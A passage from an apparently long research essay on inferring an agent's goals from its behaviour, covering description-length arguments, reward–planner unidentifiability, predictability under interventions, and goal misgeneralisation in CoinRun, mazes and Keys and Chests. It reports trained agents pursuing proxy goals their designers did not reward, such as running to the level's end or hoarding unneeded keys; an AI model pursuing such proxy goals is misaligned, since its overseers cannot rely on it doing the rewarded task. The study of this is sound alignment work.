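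Models with a prospect utility function, which treats gains and losses differently, could predict behaviour in the new task. But short-term and long-term predictions needed different learning rules, so a ranking by fit could not have picked the best rule for both. Neither could a ranking by code length, because the observer would also have to say which kind of prediction the chosen model is for.

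### Weak constraints and short descriptions

Bennett (2022) makes a more radical objection in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, arguing that the hypothesis most likely to generalise is the weakest one that accounts for the examples, not the shortest. A hypothesis here is a set of conditions that a decision must meet. Its weakness is the number of possible statements compatible with it, and its description length is the number of conditions.

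Bennett gives a small case in which the two measures conflict. There are six possible outcomes, each a set of features labelled with letters. Two rules pick out the correct outcome in both known situations. One requires feature z, and the other requires both j and k. The rule about z is shorter, but the rule about j and k is weaker, since four of the six outcomes satisfy it and only two contain z. In a new situation with features a and f, no available outcome contains z, so the shorter rule allows no decision, while the weaker rule allows exactly one.

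Bennett also compared the two measures experimentally. Each task consisted of 16 strings of eight binary digits, the first four for the input and the last four for the result of an addition or a multiplication. A program received 6, 10 or 14 of the strings and found the weakest set of rules that accounted for them, and also the shortest. It then used each set to fill in a missing digit in all 16 strings. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples. The table gives the share of trials in which the rules got every string right.

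| Task | Strings seen | Weakest rules | Shortest rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

The weakest rules did at least as well as the shortest in every row, though the difference for addition with six strings is well within the margin of error. Bennett found no trial in which the shortest rules generalised completely and the weakest did not. Bennett's later paper *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) describes the improvement as 110 to 500%, but the rates in the table are 1.1 to 5 times as high for the weakest rules, an improvement of 10 to 400%.

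These experiments provide little evidence about changed situations. Bennett tested the program on the same 16 strings from which its examples were sampled, so no test string came from outside the task. The description length also differs from MDL's because it counts conditions and has no term for how well the rules fit noisy data. Counting conditions can overstate the length of a goal hypothesis, which is a program that may generate long lists of conditions from a few lines of code.

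The proof that weakness is the best guide assumes that every possible task is equally likely. Bennett defends this assumption by arguing that the environment favours no goal over another. But an observer of agents has reason to expect some goals more than others, and treating all tasks as equally likely is as much an assumption about the world as any choice of code lengths.

In the corridor, weakness doesn't favour "reach the coin" either. If we ignore slips, both goals allow one move in each situation, so they are equally weak. A weaker rule, if the language can express it, is "go right when the coin is on the right, and otherwise do anything". This rule fits the record but makes no prediction for when the coin is on the left.

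Bennett makes a stronger argument against shortness in a later paper. If a language had a basic word for every possible condition, every rule would be one word long. A rule's length therefore depends on the language used to express it, as the comparison of reference machines also suggested. Bennett attributes the usual success of short hypotheses to how languages develop. A creature with a limited vocabulary does best to reserve its shortest expressions for rules that are useful in many tasks. On this view, a short description may be a sign that a rule generalises, but it doesn't make the rule generalise.

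### Describing how situations vary

So far the observer has encoded only the moves and taken the situations as given. A defender of compression can reply that the observer should also encode how the situations vary, including how often the coin is on the left. A coin on the left would then be a rare event within the distribution, and the MDL calculation would cover it.

For a single agent, this leaves the choice of goal unchanged. The probability of the full record is

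P(situations, moves | goal) = P(situations) × P(moves | situations, goal).

The first factor is the same for both goals, so it cancels when the observer compares them. Suppose the observer starts with no idea how often the coin is on the left, and learns this with the same method Orseau and colleagues use to learn the agent's error rate. After 200 moves with the coin on the right, the observer assigns a probability of 1/202 to the coin being on the left next time. The observer can now forecast how often the coin will move, and still has the same three-bit reason as before for predicting what the agent will do when it moves.

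The richer code can make a difference if the situations depend on the goal. For example, someone may have put the coin in the corridor to train the agent to reach it. Under "go right", the coin's presence is a coincidence. If describing that coincidence took five extra bits, the description under "reach the coin" would be two bits shorter than the one under "go right" instead of three bits longer, even with the same moves. This advantage of describing more of the world depends on the assumption that an agent trained to reach the coin acquires that goal, which a record with the coin always on the right cannot confirm.

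A code can also cover many agents at once. Suppose an observer starts by weighting the two codes with reversed lengths equally, then sees five agents step towards a coin on the left. A sixth agent has been recorded only with the coin on the right. The observer gives a probability of about 0.85 that this agent would step towards a coin on the left, compared with one half without the other five agents.

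Nobody has tested the sixth agent with the coin on the left, but the larger record supports this prediction because it includes tests of the other five agents with the coin there. How much the observer should trust the prediction depends on how similar the agents are. If the sixth agent's goal is to go right, the mixture's regret on the agent's first step to the right will be 2.66 bits, the same as when the coin first moved.

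## What does a goal predict without the agent's beliefs and planning method?

The goal "reach the coin" doesn't by itself determine which way an agent will move. So far, each goal in the corridor has come with correct beliefs about where the coin is and a planner that takes the best move 95% of the time. Suppose instead that the agent wants the coin but relies on its memory that the coin is at the right end. If someone moves the coin to the left, the agent still heads right. A step to the right would then count against the combination of this goal and correct beliefs, but not against the goal alone.

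An observer can therefore change one part of a goal hypothesis and compensate by changing another. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) studies how far this works when the planner can vary. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) holds the goal and the planner fixed and varies the agent's beliefs.

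### Splitting a policy in two

Mindermann and Armstrong count any function p from reward functions to policies as a planner, however irrational it is. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, meaning what the agent does in every state of its environment, and ask which pairs are compatible with it.

Every reward function is compatible with the agent's policy π, because some planner turns it into π, even if only by ignoring the reward and always outputting π. Most of these planner-reward pairs look contrived, but compression doesn't remove them all, since three of the most contrived are among the shortest.

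| Planner | Reward function | What the pair attributes to an agent that goes to the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: outputs π for any reward function | Zero everywhere | It wants nothing and goes to the coin anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π would take, 0 for any other | It wants only to make the moves it makes |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π would take, 0 for any other | It hates the moves it makes and always does what it hates most |

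The anti-greedy pair reverses both the greedy pair's reward function and its planner's response to reward, and the two reversals cancel.

Each of the three pairs takes only slightly more bits to write down than a program for the policy π. The indifferent planner adds an instruction to ignore the reward function and run π. In the greedy pair, the reward function runs π and returns 1 if the result matches the action being scored, and the planner is a short loop that finds the action with the highest reward.

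No compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy either, because a short program can apply any planner to its reward function and so produce π. Let a be the number of bits this program adds, and b the number that it takes to build the indifferent pair from π. Then for every compatible pair,

K(indifferent pair) ≤ K(π) + b ≤ K(p, R) + a + b.

If a and b add up to 50 bits, the indifferent pair is within 50 bits of the shortest compatible pair, whatever that pair is. The same argument works for the other two.

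The argument works only in a language where these operations are short. Mindermann and Armstrong call a language c-reasonable if turning a compatible pair into one of the three, or into its own double negation, never adds more than c bits. This condition excludes languages, permitted by the invariance theorem, that give a favoured pair a one-digit name and make all the others long.

### The opposite goal

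Double negation preserves the policy for any pair of planner and reward function. If −p is the planner that responds to each reward function as p responds to its negative, then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. In the corridor, "reach the coin" with a planner that usually takes the best move gives the same policy as "avoid the coin" with a planner that usually takes the worst. If stating the two negations takes two extra bits, the totals after the 200 recorded moves and one step towards a coin on the left are as follows.

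| Hypothesis | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the 200 moves | Bits for the test step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go right, usually taking the best move | 17 | 57.3 | 4.3 | 78.6 |
| Reach the coin, usually taking the best move | 20 | 57.3 | 0.1 | 77.4 |
| Avoid the coin, usually taking the worst move | 22 | 57.3 | 0.1 | 79.4 |

The test step doesn't change the two-bit gap between reaching and avoiding the coin. Every later move takes the same number of bits to encode under both hypotheses, wherever the coin is, so their odds stay at 4 to 1. These odds also depend on the language. Negating a pair twice restores the original, so in a c-reasonable language neither the pair nor its negation can be more than c bits longer than the other, but either can be the longer one.

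The redundancy claim holds for these two hypotheses, but only because no behaviour could distinguish them, in new situations or old ones. The commitment claim also holds, since both hypotheses make the same prediction everywhere. An observer who only wants to predict the agent's moves can ignore the difference, but one who wants to help the agent can't, because the helper should bring the coin closer under one hypothesis and take it away under the other. Mindermann and Armstrong show that if a helper knows nothing about the reward function, then whatever it does, there is some reward function for which its regret (the shortfall from the best achievable result) is at least half the largest regret possible.

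### Is the sensible pair any longer?

For the corridor agent, the shortest program for the policy may well be "find the coin and step towards it". The sensible pair could then be the shortest by a few bits. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that when the agent is a human, a pair most people would find sensible is much longer than the degenerate ones.

One reason they give is that a sensible pair has to contain a lot of detail. In experiments on anchoring, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes how much that person will pay for goods. A sensible pair must specify how large this mistake is and why it seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, and under the indifferent and greedy ones the person never makes a mistake.

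Human judgement about what counts as a mistake also varies. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people assess their own values differently when the order of the questions changes. A sensible pair of goal and planning method would have to specify many such things that the policy does not determine, and each one adds bits to the description.

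These are good reasons to think that the sensible pair is long, but they don't show that it is longer than the shortest program for the policy, which for a human must also be very long. That program might calculate what the person wants and then plan for it with the person's usual mistakes. The degenerate pairs would then contain this same program plus a few instructions, so they would be slightly longer than the sensible pair. Mindermann and Armstrong's third reason, the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality, is weak evidence either way. The result about opposite goals doesn't depend on the conjecture.

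One can split the history of the universe in a similar way, into an empty initial state and a law that lists every event. Few physicists would consider this an objection to preferring simple laws. But a physicist who only wants to know what will happen doesn't care which parts of a correct theory are laws and which are initial conditions, whereas people who attribute goals often care about the division because they want to know what the agent is trying to achieve.

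Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. The appendices to the 2017 version of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* consider adding running time to description length. This penalises the greedy pair if its planner checks the reward of every action, because each check runs π again, so ten possible actions mean ten runs per move. But a planner that can read the reward function's code needs only a short addition to recognise this type of reward function and run π once.

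Limiting only the planner's length, or only the reward function's, also fails. The greedy planner is about as short as a planner can be, and no reward function is shorter than one that is zero everywhere. Requiring the two to have similar lengths would exclude the three pairs in the table, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest.

### What a known policy leaves open

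In Mindermann and Armstrong's problem, the observer knows what the agent does in every state, so there is nothing left to predict in that environment. The observer in the corridor has only 200 moves and must work out the rest of the policy. Mindermann and Armstrong's result doesn't refute the commitment claim. If compression leads the observer to a policy of stepping towards the coin, every pair built from that policy predicts a step to the left when the coin is on the left.

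All three pairs fit the old policy perfectly, but they can disagree when someone changes the environment. Suppose the coin is on the right and the agent moves by pressing one of two buttons. Someone then swaps the wiring so that the left button moves the agent right. The indifferent planner repeats the old policy and presses the right button. The greedy planner does the same, because it is rewarded for pressing that button regardless of the coin. A planner that works out each button's effect from a correct model of the new wiring presses the left button, so a single press after the swap distinguishes it from the other two.

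To get these predictions, the observer has to specify what each planner would do under the new wiring, which a policy for the old wiring doesn't determine. The test also rules out fewer pairs than it seems to. An observer who knows how the agent behaves under both wirings can treat the wiring as part of the state and build a new indifferent pair from the policy that covers both. The double negation of the sensible pair doesn't need rebuilding, because it gives the same actions as the sensible pair in every environment.

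When a prediction fails, the observer also has to decide whether to change the goal, the beliefs or the planning method. The 2017 version of Mindermann and Armstrong's paper describes a person who rationally pursues one goal in ordinary conditions but acts as if pursuing another after being drugged or manipulated. The hypothesis "always rational, with the ordinary goal" predicts the same behaviour in both conditions, so it is wrong about the manipulated person. The observer can repair it by saying either that the manipulated person rationally pursues a different goal, or that the goal is unchanged and the manipulation has overridden the person's planning. Both repairs fit everything the person does. Both also have to describe the manipulated behaviour, either in the reward function or in the planner, so their lengths may not differ by much.

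### Goals that new environments can separate

Amin and Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* addresses an ambiguity that is easier to resolve, because it assumes that the agent plans perfectly. The paper divides this ambiguity into two kinds. *Representational* unidentifiability comes from the choice of units for rewards. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the observer doesn't need to tell them apart.

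*Experimental* unidentifiability comes from watching the agent in too few environments. In their example, an agent in a maze takes a shortest path to cell x from wherever it starts. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or cell y is slightly rewarding too and the agent passes through it when that doesn't lengthen the trip. The observer can find out by moving the walls. One new maze shows that y is rewarding, and another shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four.

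An experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will can find the rewards of 100 states to within 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in 21 experiments. At first, the experimenter pairs off the states in each experiment and lets the agent choose within each pair whether to stay or switch. This halves the number of candidates for the best state, so seven experiments find the best state and seven more find the worst. In each remaining state, the experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α. Accepting the gamble shows that the state is worth no more than the gamble, and refusing it shows that the state is worth no less. Seven rounds of halving the range of α are enough to locate every state's reward to within 0.01.

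Estimates from a single environment are much worse. In simulated 10-by-10 mazes with rewards of 0, 1 and 10, Amin and Singh's best estimate from one maze was off by more than 5 on average in its least accurate cell. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to remove the ambiguity, with the aim of generalising to new tasks and not only imitating the agent in old ones.

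This is strong evidence against the redundancy claim, at least for agents that plan perfectly. But an agent that has the goal −R and perfectly minimises it makes the same choices as one that maximises R, including which gambles it accepts, so the experimenter would report R, the opposite of its goal. Mindermann and Armstrong count this as a third kind of unidentifiability. It comes from not knowing how rational the agent is, and more environments do not necessarily remove it.

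### Two beliefs, one record

Knowing the goal and the planner isn't enough to predict what the agent will do either. Bellot and colleagues assume that the observer has measurements of the agent's utility and that the agent takes whichever action it expects to be best. They also assume that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions are exactly right in the recorded environment, a condition they call grounding. The observer of the corridor has far less information than these assumptions provide.

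In one example, an AI agent chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a disease. An outcome of 1 is good and 0 is bad, and the patient's blood pressure is also coded as 0 or 1. Patients come in five equally common types, which the observer can't tell apart. The agent's world model, its picture of what causes what, could be either A or B.

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Outcome in the record, treatment 0 / 1 | Blood pressure fixed at 1, model A, treatment 0 / 1 | Blood pressure fixed at 1, model B, treatment 0 / 1 |
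|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

Both models fit the record exactly, and in both, treatment 1 is better for the recorded patients, by 0.6 to 0.4. Now every patient starts taking a second drug that fixes blood pressure at 1. An agent with model A expects 0.2 from treatment 0 and 0.8 from treatment 1, so it chooses treatment 1. An agent with model B expects 0.8 and 0.4, so it chooses treatment 0.

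The models' predictions differ only for patients of types 2, 3 and 5. These patients' blood pressure was always 0 in the record, so the record doesn't show how they would do if it were 1. We couldn't learn this from a larger sample of patients who don't take the drug, just as we couldn't distinguish the goals in the corridor from more moves with the coin on the right.

### When an observer can rule out an action

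Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new environment if there is an action it would not choose under any world model that fits the record. The agent is strongly predictable if the same action is best under every such model. With only two treatments, ruling one out leaves the other, so the two notions are equivalent here.

The observer can rule out treatment 0 only if the least that treatment 1 could achieve is more than the most that treatment 0 could achieve. Patients whose blood pressure was already 1 make up 0.4 of the total. Treatment 1 works for all of them and treatment 0 for half, which contributes 0.4 and 0.2 to the two averages. The remaining 0.6 of the patients could all fail to recover under treatment 1 and all recover under treatment 0. Treatment 1 would then average 0.4 and treatment 0 would average 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, a difference of −0.4. If those patients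 instead all recovered under treatment 1 and none did under treatment 0, treatment 0 would average 0.2 and treatment 1 would average 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, a difference of −0.8. Since both differences are negative, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

Their Theorem 1 generalises this comparison. Let z be the value at which someone fixes a variable, P_d(z) the probability of that value in the record when the agent takes action d, and E_d[Y | z] the average utility in those cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the agent has no other information about the case, the observer can rule out action d* if and only if some other action d satisfies

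E_d[Y | z] P_d(z) − (E_d*[Y | z] P_d*(z) + 1 − P_d*(z)) > 0.

The first term is the lowest value d could have, with every unrecorded case counted as a failure. The bracketed part is the highest value d* could have, with every unrecorded case counted as a success. If the agent also sees some context c, such as the patient's age, each term includes only the recorded cases with both c and z, and the observer divides each term by P(c, z) + 1 − P(z), calculated for that term's action.

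The result depends heavily on how common the new condition was in the record. Suppose treatment 1 still works for every patient with a blood pressure of 1 and treatment 0 for half of them, but such patients make up a share q of the record. The left-hand side becomes 1.5q − 1, so the observer can rule out treatment 0 if q is more than two thirds. This makes precise the familiar idea that one can predict behaviour in new conditions if they aren't too new.

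The bounds change when the observer knows less about the agent or the new environment. A lower bound of −1 means the record gives no information.

| What the observer knows | Lower bound on treatment 1's advantage | Lower bound on treatment 0's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The drug fixes blood pressure at 1, and the agent's beliefs match the record exactly | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, but the agent's probabilities may differ from the record by up to 0.1 in total | −0.55 | −0.88 |
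| The agent pursues its own idea of health, which is at least 90% likely to count a recorded good outcome as good | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Blood pressure is 1 in 90% of new patients, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure has changed | −1 | −1 |

The last row is an instance of a general theorem. If the agent learns that some mechanism has changed but not how, no record of its past behaviour can rule out any action. Records from several environments or knowledge of which variables share hidden causes can narrow the bounds.

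### The shortest package

These bounds treat every world model that fits the record as equally possible. An observer who uses MDL instead favors shorter descriptions, and can count the bits of the goal, the planner and the world model together. The combination with the smallest total includes one particular world model, so it makes a definite prediction about the second drug.

Models A and B would probably not be part of that package. A simpler model treats blood pressure as a marker, so changing it has no effect on anyone's outcome and the averages stay as recorded, at 0.4 for treatment 0 and 0.6 for treatment 1. Another simple model treats blood pressure as a cause of the outcome and assumes that nothing hidden influences both. In the record, treatment 0 works for half the patients with a blood pressure of 1 and treatment 1 works for all of them, so this model predicts averages of 0.5 and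 1 under the second drug.

Both simple models need only five numbers: the share of patients with a blood pressure of 1, and the success rate of each treatment at each level of blood pressure. Models A and B also need the responses of three types of patient to each treatment at a blood pressure they never had. Treatment 1 is the better choice under both simple models. The example stipulates that blood pressure affects the disease, which excludes the marker model, but an observer who didn't know this could choose the marker model and still predict the same treatment.

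So the commitment claim holds if MDL covers the whole package, but the prediction is still only as good as the reason for thinking that the agent's beliefs are simple. Suppose the observer keeps the five types and fills in the six missing outcomes, two for each of types 2, 3 and 5, in every possible way. Of the 64 resulting models, 42 favour treatment 1, 15 give a tie and seven favour treatment 0, with Model B the most extreme of those seven. An observer who weighted all 64 equally would put the probability that the agent considers treatment 1 strictly better at about two thirds, which makes treatment 1 a reasonable bet but is far from ruling out treatment 0.

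Any other weighting is an assumption about the agent. The observer measures the length of a world model in the observer's language, while the agent formed its beliefs through its own learning. If that learning also favours models that are short by a similar measure, the shortest package has a good chance of matching the agent. The observer can't confirm the match from the record, because the agent would have chosen treatment 1 for the recorded patients under any of these models.

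### Causal models by compression

Compression can be a better basis for choosing between world models when the records are more varied. Liang, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025), in *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression*, study data from several environments that share most of their mechanisms. A description that encodes each shared mechanism once and refers back to it takes fewer bits than one that repeats it for every environment.

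This can favour one direction of cause and effect over the other. Suppose Y equals X plus random noise with variance 1, and X has variance 1 in one environment and 4 in another. A model in which X causes Y needs four numbers: the strength of the effect, the noise variance and the two variances of X. A model in which Y causes X can fit the same data, but the strength of the effect is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, and the variance of Y and the noise variance also change, so it needs six numbers. If each number takes 10 bits, the first model is 20 bits shorter, even though both give the data the same probability.

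Similarly, in the medical example, suppose 80% of patients at a second hospital have a blood pressure of 1, and each treatment's success rate at each blood pressure level is the same as at the first hospital. Given only the new share, a model with blood pressure as a cause correctly implies that the overall success rates rise from 0.4 to 0.47 for treatment 0 and from 0.6 to 0.87 for treatment 1. The marker model implies that a change in blood pressure alone would leave these rates at 0.4 and 0.6, so it needs more numbers to account for the rise.

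However, this doesn't prove that blood pressure is a cause. The second hospital's patients may differ in some hidden way that affects both their blood pressure and their recovery. Liang and colleagues point out that if nobody knows what changed between two environments, the differences could come from changes to any or all of the variables. In that case, without restrictions on the possible models, even data from many environments can at best narrow the choice to a Markov equivalence class, a set of causal models that imply the same statistical independences.

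They respond by giving up on finding a true causal model in such cases. Algorithmic causality, as they define it, is a property of the program that compression selects, not of the data. The selected program depends on the coding machine. One machine they describe writes out every probability in a full table, so all distributions take the same number of bits and no causal model is shorter than another.

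MDL can also treat two environments as alike when they aren't if it has too little data. Liang and colleagues simulated ten environments in which the distribution of one variable came from two, four or seven mechanisms. With ten samples per environment, choosing by fit alone tended to select the true number of mechanisms and sometimes more, while also counting the model's length favoured a smaller number that explained the data well enough. With seven true mechanisms, MDL used more of them as the number of samples grew.

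An observer can use the same method to infer the agent's beliefs, but only if the agent's choices vary between environments in a way that reveals those beliefs. Otherwise the observer has compressed a description of the patients and assumed that the agent would describe them the same way.

### What an intervention tests

The observer could also give the patients the second drug. Their recovery would show whether model A or model B is true of them, while the agent's choice of treatment shows which model the agent acts on. A grounded agent has correct beliefs about the recorded environment but may be wrong about the new one, so the patients' recovery doesn't reveal what the agent will choose unless the agent also learns of it.

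Suppose the agent follows its best option with probability 0.95, as in the corridor, and now chooses treatment 0. This choice favours model B over model A with a likelihood ratio of 19, the same ratio as for a step towards the coin on the left.

That ratio applies only if the goal and planner are the same in both packages. An agent with model A would also choose treatment 0 if its planner had a fixed habit of giving the milder treatment to anyone who takes another drug. The observer can't tell from one choice whether the agent has this habit or believes model B. If the observer then held blood pressure fixed without using a drug, only an agent with model B would still choose treatment 0. If the observer instead gave a second drug that doesn't affect blood pressure, only an agent with the habit would still choose it.

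With enough interventions, an observer who knows an agent's goal can recover its beliefs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem that if an agent's utility is known and the agent remains perfectly optimal across a suitable range of interventions, its behaviour identifies the causal structure of everything that affects the utility. The survey contrasts such an agent with a thermostat, which keeps the temperature steady only while the mechanisms around it stay the same. An agent that keeps succeeding after someone changes those mechanisms needs some model of what each one does.

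*General agents contain world models* (2025) varies the goal instead of the mechanisms. It considers agents that can carry out long sequences of assigned goals with a limited failure rate relative to the best possible agent. An agent's choices across these goals determine an approximate model of how its environment works. The model becomes more accurate as the agent fails less often or handles longer sequences, and with long enough sequences it can become arbitrarily accurate even if the agent often fails. Since the method uses the agent's responses to many goals, a record of the agent pursuing one goal in one place wouldn't be enough.

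Conversely, an intervention can reveal a goal by fixing the agent's beliefs. In an example from the 2017 version of Mindermann and Armstrong's paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house of kings and tens, which only four tens can beat. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice must either call, in which case the better hand wins the money, or fold.

Alice calls, perhaps because she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that Bob is unlikely to hold four tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that he does hold four tens. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but calling is rational for both because they come with different beliefs.

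If Alice could see that Bob's hand was weaker than hers, she would call if she wanted to win the money and fold if she wanted Bob to win. The observer could now use her call, which was uninformative before, to distinguish the two goals, because her beliefs about Bob's cards would be the same under either goal. The observer would still have to assume that Alice tries to get what she wants, since she would also call if she wanted Bob to win but reliably did the opposite of what she wanted.

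If Alice were a computer program, the observer could also read her code. One version of the program estimates the chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The variable names make the difference obvious, but the observer can use them to learn what Alice wants only if they mean what they appear to mean. A human brain has no such labels, so the observer would have to work out what its parts represent before reading a goal from them.

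## Do trained AI systems generalise as the shortest goal hypothesis predicts?

When the agent is a trained neural network, the learning method has its own preference for simplicity, separate from the observer's code. This is part of its *inductive bias*, a tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. If the coin is always at the right end, going right earns the same reward as reaching the coin, so the learner's bias determines which policy training produces. Similarly, the 200 moves in the corridor fit more than one goal, and the observer's code determines which one the observer attributes. The observer's prediction about a coin on the left will be right only if the bias and the code happen to agree, which can be checked by moving the coin.

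### The coin in CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran this check in CoinRun, the video game behind the corridor example. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points. The game generates its levels randomly, so memorising a few sequences of moves doesn't help. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put it in random places the agent could reach.

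The agents still got through the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers rewarded.

"Go right" was the better prediction and also the shorter hypothesis on the plain machine, at 17 bits against 20. This only weakly supports compression, because we assumed those lengths, and "go right" is the longer hypothesis on the detector machine. Langosco and colleagues didn't measure the length of either goal.

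"Go right" wasn't a perfect description of the agents either. The researchers estimated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. The trained agents missed it less often, so the coin had some influence on them. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, misgeneralisation became much rarer, and raising that percentage reduced it further.

Every level ended in a tall wall, so moving the coin couldn't distinguish "go right" from a third goal, "go to the wall". The researchers therefore built levels with an end wall the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

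The training method also produces a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them across 950 images. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall. The same training process thus gave the two components different substitutes for the coin, so the learner may have more than one bias.

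### Which goal was shorter?

Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in three other games.

| Game | In training | At test | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Generally went to the right-hand end |
| Maze, first version | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
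| Maze, second version | Yellow diagonal line in a random place | Yellow gem and red diagonal line | Went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials |
| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Tended to collect all the keys before opening the last chest |

The first maze resembles CoinRun. The goal "the top right corner" has a short description in a language with coordinates, and "the cheese" has one in a language with names for objects.

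Position can't explain the result in the second maze, because the yellow line was in a different place each time. On the plain machine, a program can detect yellow by checking one cell, but it has to compare several cells to detect a diagonal. So "go to the yellow thing" would be shorter than "go to the line", and MDL would predict the agents' usual choice. On a machine with built-in routines for both colours and shapes, the two goals could be equally long, so MDL would predict neither choice.

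Keys and Chests is the hardest case for the shortest hypothesis. The agent uses up a key to open each chest and is rewarded only for opening chests. "Open chests" is about as short as a goal can be. Combined with a planner that works out that chests need keys, it also explains why the agent collected keys in training, when keys were scarce. An observer who chose this hypothesis would expect the agent to stop collecting keys once it had enough. But the agents sought out keys they had no use for. Some even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys they were carrying.

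Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, which takes longer to state than "open chests". They suggest that the agents may have learned this goal because they succeed at it more often, which would make it easier to learn. A defender of MDL could reply that grabbing every key requires less planning, and that a shorter planner could make up for a longer goal. This may be true, but it would be a prediction only if someone had counted the bits for each combination of goal and planner before the test.

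### One path, three policies

Langosco and colleagues also applied Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices to a small grid-world, using one possible goal for each accessible square. They considered a policy that succeeds in a maze with a fixed start and goal. The policy might go to the goal wherever it is, or to the square where the goal used to be. Or it might have memorised a single path and behave randomly off that path.

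On the training path, the agent mixture had a code length of 5.7 and the device mixture 20.8, so the probability that the system was an agent was at least 0.9999. The path is the same for all three policies, so an observer who had seen only this path would assign each policy the same probability of being an agent.

| Behaviour after the change | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability of an agent |
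|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal's new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the goal's old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets lost away from the memorised path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

For the memorised path, the test overturned the conclusion that the system had a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralisation allows for this by requiring the agent mixture to beat the device mixture on paths from the new environment, so the training record alone is not enough to apply it.

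### When distinguishing levels are rare

In CoinRun, displacing the coin in 2% of training levels made a large difference. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when such levels are much rarer. It compares the true goal with a *proxy goal*, which leads to similar behaviour in most training levels but very different behaviour in some new ones.

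They call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen amount C. This definition is narrower than the one for a distinguishing situation, which only requires the two goals to predict different actions. For example, if the cheese lies on the only path to the corner, a mouse heading for the corner collects it without loss. That level is non-distinguishing, even though a mouse that wanted only the cheese might stop there.

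In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, levels that distinguish the proxy from the true goal make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues score success from 0 to 1 and assume that training finds some policy within ε of the best average score. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses more than C on average on distinguishing levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α in training and more than βC in deployment. If α is no larger than ε, training can end with this policy. For example, if α is 0.001, ε is 0.01, β is 1 and C is 0.5, training can end with a policy that loses at most 0.001 in training but more than 0.5 in deployment.

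The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but not that it is likely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they don't model inductive bias, so their result doesn't predict which goal a particular learner will acquire.

They propose training for *minimax expected regret* as a remedy. An adversary chooses the levels where the current policy falls furthest short of the best achievable score. If the policy goes to the corner whether or not the cheese is there, the adversary puts the cheese elsewhere. They prove that a policy within ε of the best possible worst-case regret also scores within ε of the best achievable on any distribution of the allowed levels.

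They tested the idea in three grid-worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner, in another it was usually on a dish, and the third was a version of Keys and Chests. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with extra runs at zero and 100%. They compared three training methods:

- Domain randomisation draws levels at random from the fixed training mixture.
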